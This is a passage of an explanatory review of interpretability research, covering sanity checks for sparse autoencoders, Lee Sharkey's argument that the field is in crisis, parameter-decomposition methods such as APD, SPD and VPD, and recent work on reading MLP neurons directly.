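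In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues later used this distinction to argue that SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts a researcher can already name but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. The probing studies mostly tested how well SAEs act on known concepts. The question-mark latent is a small example of discovery, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets with ordinary probes once they knew how to look.

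### Random baselines

Conversely, an SAE can score well without having found the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data with known features, as Sharkey had in 2022. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in Sharkey's.

When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the problem was solvable. The other three kinds tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all of those were the most common ones.

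The team then trained SAEs on real language models with some of the SAEs' parameters frozen at random values. One version had frozen decoder directions, so it could learn only when to use them. Another had a frozen encoder, which largely fixed what each latent responded to. A looser version let the decoder directions change, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

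| | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same. The looser version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.90. At one sparsity level, the best single latent for a concept classified it with 70% accuracy whether the SAE's directions were trained or random.

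The near-ties are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a lot of learning. It allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a completely unrelated direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The strictly random versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Still, their results make it harder to cite good benchmark scores as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

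### Sharkey's claim of a crisis

In June 2025 Sharkey published *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, based on a talk he gave at Google DeepMind. He used Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers work within a shared paradigm until unsolved anomalies pile up and cause a crisis. Sharkey divided mechanistic interpretability into two waves. Researchers in the first studied individual neurons, until polysemantic neurons became too big a problem. The second began in 2022 and relied on SAEs and related methods. He argued that the second wave was now in crisis too, though he warned that the post was "vague and handwavy".

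His list of anomalies begins with the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, which he thinks causes many of the field's other confusions. Some features seem to occupy several dimensions, and it is unclear where one feature ends and the next begins. He also lists the unexplained geometry of features, which the January 2025 review had raised, and the findings of Leask and colleagues. He thinks splitting and absorption suggest that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise. Researchers also disagree about what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads, and results on practical tasks are mixed.

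Sharkey described Smith and colleagues' report as apparently "the straw that broke the camel's back", but most of his own objections were older. His doubts about unused distinctions and overly fine-grained features dated from 2023. In May 2024 he and Braun's team wrote that SAEs may learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation. He also co-wrote an early account of the meta-SAE results that year. Only the item on his list about practical tasks rests mainly on the negative results of 2025. Those results seem to have affected other researchers' willingness to question SAEs more than his own views.

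The two sets of criticisms are also not fully independent. Smith and colleagues cited absorption as a reason for pessimism and referred readers to Sharkey's January 2025 review for more of the problems with SAEs.

"Crisis" is a judgement about the mood of a field, and Sharkey acknowledged that some researchers didn't share it. He said that second-wave methods could still make real progress and praised Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work as "very nice". But he also listed part of that work among the partial solutions to the problem of representations that span layers, and he considers these solutions either inconsistent with one another or unhelpful with the other anomalies. Smith and colleagues called Matryoshka SAEs an optimistic sign because a fairly small change to the loss had made substantial progress on absorption. Matryoshka SAEs still don't define "feature", and Sharkey proposed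 looking for a definition in the network's parameters.

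## From activations to parameters: the argument about computation and its tests

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey defined a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, meaning a part of the learned algorithm that the network uses on some inputs but not others. This definition starts from the mechanism, whereas researchers who train SAEs start by finding directions in the activations and then ask what the network does with them. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that the SAE approach identifies the variables of a computation but not the computation itself.

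One of his examples is the days of the week, which some networks arrange in a circle on a plane in activation space, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees (360/7) apart. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), multiplying by the matrix with rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62) moves Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Sunday back to Monday. This one rotation gives the next day for all seven days.

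An SAE might instead learn one latent for "the day after Tuesday", another for "the day after Wednesday" and so on. All the labels would be correct, but the researcher would have to explain seven latents when the network uses one rotation. Sharkey suspects the rotation is also why the days form a circle. He accepts that networks use the individual directions too, since processing a sentence about going to the shop on Monday requires only the direction for Monday.

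Transcoders can still have this problem, even though they model the step from a layer's input to its output. Sharkey's other example is a layer that copies its input. If the activations contain a million features, a transcoder needs a million latents, one to copy each feature, to describe a layer that does only one thing.

Sharkey acknowledged that both examples depend on networks containing such shared operations. They also do not count against every method that works on activations. He pointed to Anthropic's MOLTs (mixtures of linear transforms), which look for multidimensional transformations instead of single directions.

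### Splitting up the parameters

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Sharkey introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. They treated all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looked for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Many sets of vectors have this sum, so APD adds two requirements: each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. Sharkey explained to Filan, in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that the team measured simplicity by adding up the ranks of a component's matrices. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix acts on, which is two for the weekday rotation. A rank-one matrix takes the size of its input along one direction and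 outputs a proportional amount along another.

Anthropic's toy model of superposition shows how the demands work together. It squeezes its input x through a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to rebuild it:

y = ReLU(WWᵀx + b)

W has one row for each input feature and one column for each hidden unit. Suppose there are three features and two hidden units. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and let b = 0. If only the first feature is on, x = (1, 0, 0) and WWᵀx = (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which correctly matches the input.

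We can split W into three rank-one matrices that add up to W, each keeping one row and having zeros elsewhere. The first matrix alone still turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0). Adding the other two at any strength between 0 and 1 changes only the negative numbers that ReLU removes, so this input doesn't need them. Splitting W by hidden unit instead gives two rank-one matrices, but the second and third features would each need both. Keeping W whole requires only one component per input, but that component has rank two. The split by rows is therefore the best of the three, and each row is a mechanism.

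To find components like these, APD runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It then runs the network again with only the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

APD was computationally demanding and hard to use, and Sharkey called it "extremely janky". Every component is as large as the original network, so splitting a billion parameters into a million components would take a quadrillion numbers. A tiny change in the weights can also change which components are in the top k, which makes the output change abruptly. The gradients can be wrong too. If an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to the responsible weights has almost no effect, so APD may rate a crucial mechanism as unimportant.

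Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, fixed much of this. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components. A small extra network predicts how important each subcomponent is on a given input, and training tests the predictions by weakening the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts. This also dealt with a worry Labenz had raised about APD, that an unused component could hide that the others had learned a different algorithm. SPD keeps switching unused components on at random, so a component hiding such a difference would spoil the output.

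### The test on a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Sharkey managed the project. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 and then runs the model with altered weights:

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

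Each u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent. Its strength m_c can range from its importance g_c to 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on and one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Δ is the original matrix minus all the subcomponents, and its importance is always 0. VPD uses random strengths, as SPD did, but also searches for the strengths that damage the output most.

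The search is meant to rule out false explanations. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, each of which makes the model produce the right output on that text alone. This would work perfectly with all the other components switched off, but it would be a lookup table and reveal nothing about the model's algorithm. The lookup table would fail under VPD, which requires the output to stay right with any mixture of the unneeded components switched on.

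The team split the model's 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the embeddings. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows the model's cross-entropy loss when different subcomponents run without Δ. "Compute recovered" is how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Compute recovered |
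| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A person trying to explain one output would use the short lists in the last two rows, which recover only 8–12% of the compute. That is close to the 10% for GPT-4's SAE, which Sharkey's own review had used against SAEs. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their result better because they replaced the weights of every layer, while the SAE replaced the activations at one. They also warn that the comparison assumes the two models were trained with similar efficiency. The comparison is weak evidence for either method because the models differ so much in size.

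The comparison with transcoders on the same model is more informative. The team replaced all four MLP layers and counted the active parts in three ways, including by the total number of active parameters. On each count, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But VPD had been trained on the model's output, while the transcoders had been trained on activations. When the team matched the training objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, although it did better when scored on an objective it hadn't been trained on. Work on end-to-end SAEs had already shown that training on the output reduces the number of latents needed. Much of VPD's apparent advantage may therefore come from its training target rather than from working with parameters.

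The result on feature splitting is stronger. The team trained VPD with between half and four times the original number of available subcomponents. Each time, about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents fired at least once per million tokens, while sparsity and reconstruction stayed roughly constant. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary, from 4,000 to 32,000. Sharkey had predicted VPD's stable count from the requirement that components add up to the original weights, though the team attributes it more to the random and adversarial tests.

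VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder latents. The test gave a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD scored much worse until the team ignored importance values below 0.1, a cutoff they justify by noting that it barely affects the loss. Transcoders trained on the model's output scored lower.

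The attention layers provide the best evidence that parameters can reveal what is hard to see in activations. Many heads attend to the previous token, and one seems to specialise in this. VPD found a pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, that produce previous-token attention across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. Sharkey had listed representations that span heads among the problems SAE research couldn't explain cleanly.

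The team also edited a single subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, did better when trained on 947 examples. When trained on 10 examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The team describes this edit as a cherry-picked example.

VPD also falls short of its own standard. When the adversary takes 20 steps to find damaging strengths, the output stays moderately close to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.83. At 320 steps the divergence is 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents completely change the output. The team doesn't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits the model isn't really using, but it has no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

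Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that they have not yet explained the model's computation, the aim that motivated the method. They traced how subcomponents influence one another when the model chooses a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket. The resulting graphs record the strength of each influence but not the function that turns one value into the next, so nobody could calculate the model's output from them. They have found candidates for the parts of the computation, but how those parts combine at the MLP neurons is still mostly unknown.

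### Objections to parameter decomposition

Adam Shai, commenting on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, doubted that switching from activations to parameters was so fundamental a change. He rewrote Sharkey's argument with "activation decomposition" in place of "parameter decomposition", defined mechanisms as circuits of activations, and thought the result read just as well. He added that many researchers already count a representation as real only if it affects what the network does, which is why they test representations with interventions.

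Sharkey replied that he had not claimed a new paradigm, and that the method naturally resembles the work whose problems it is meant to solve. He still expected it to reduce confusion about terms such as "feature" and "circuit". His reply doesn't explain what parameters offer that activations can't. Bushnaq and colleagues later gave a more specific answer, which is that a transcoder is a different and usually much wider network, so it can learn computations that the original couldn't perform. Any mixture of parameter components, however, is a possible setting of the original network's weights. The results on feature splitting fit this answer, but the matched comparison of sparsity and reconstruction gives it little support.

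Another commenter questioned Sharkey's claim that there can be no "missing mechanisms" if the components add up to the whole network. The commenter argued that researchers might explain many small components and be left with a large one they can't explain, like the dark matter of SAEs. In VPD that leftover is Δ, and removing it raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Dropping the subcomponents that VPD rates as unimportant on a given input raises the loss more. Sharkey is right that the full sum leaves nothing out, but the short list of subcomponents that a person would read is incomplete.

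A third commenter asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms both need the full value of the same weight. They can't split it, and with enough overlap the only valid decomposition might be the entire network. VPD's result makes this worst case look unlikely for one small model, which needed only about 2% of its live subcomponents per token, though using so few increased the loss considerably.

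Sharkey doesn't think a perfect decomposition exists. In one toy example, SPD had split a matrix into 50 subcomponents, which the paper then treated as one component of rank 50. Labenz asked how the team knew they belonged together. Sharkey answered that researchers can choose how finely to divide a network, and that some choices look better than others, for instance when reconstruction suddenly gets worse beyond a certain point. But "none of these decompositions are right", he said, whether of activations or parameters, because they all divide something continuous into separate pieces. Leask and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about SAE dictionaries. Sharkey's view weakens any claim that parameter decomposition finds a network's true parts, but not the claim that its approximations are more useful.

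### Reading the neurons directly

In 2026 several researchers argued that MLP neurons might not need decomposing. Arora, Wu and colleagues found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE latents. In October Cammarata, Sharkey's colleague at Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from those dog neurons.

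Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative halves of each neuron's activation range separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to neurons whose role gradually extends to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

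In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model selected for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. A judge model also used written descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the alternatives were random text, which makes the test easier.

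*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron that adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the samples studied, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

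The evidence on sparsity is less clear for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still far above the 7.8% in the Qwen test. Across the same models, the number needed rose about twentyfold. That leaves many more neurons to read for each token, though it doesn't show that they are unreadable.

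If the neuron results hold up, SAEs lose much of their original purpose, which was to replace neurons that nobody could label. Researchers could avoid reconstruction error and absorption by studying the network's own units, but they would not necessarily get better tools for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, similar to the results for SAE probes in earlier tests. But neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped auditors find hidden behaviours.

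For parameter decomposition, by contrast, neurons already meet two of the requirements. An MLP's output matrix has one column per neuron, and splitting it by column gives rank-one pieces that add up exactly to the original. The remaining question is whether some other split needs fewer pieces per token. In 2025 Sharkey told Filan that if networks favour their neurons as a basis, APD should find that basis by itself. In that case, training a decomposition of the MLP layers would use a lot of compute to recover the neurons.

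Sharkey and his co-authors touched on this question in April 2026, six months before Cammarata's essay. They noted an argument that neurons are a more efficient basis than researchers had thought, but maintained that a network's computations may not align with its neurons. Their case is stronger for attention layers, because these have no MLP neurons and VPD found computations there spread across several heads.
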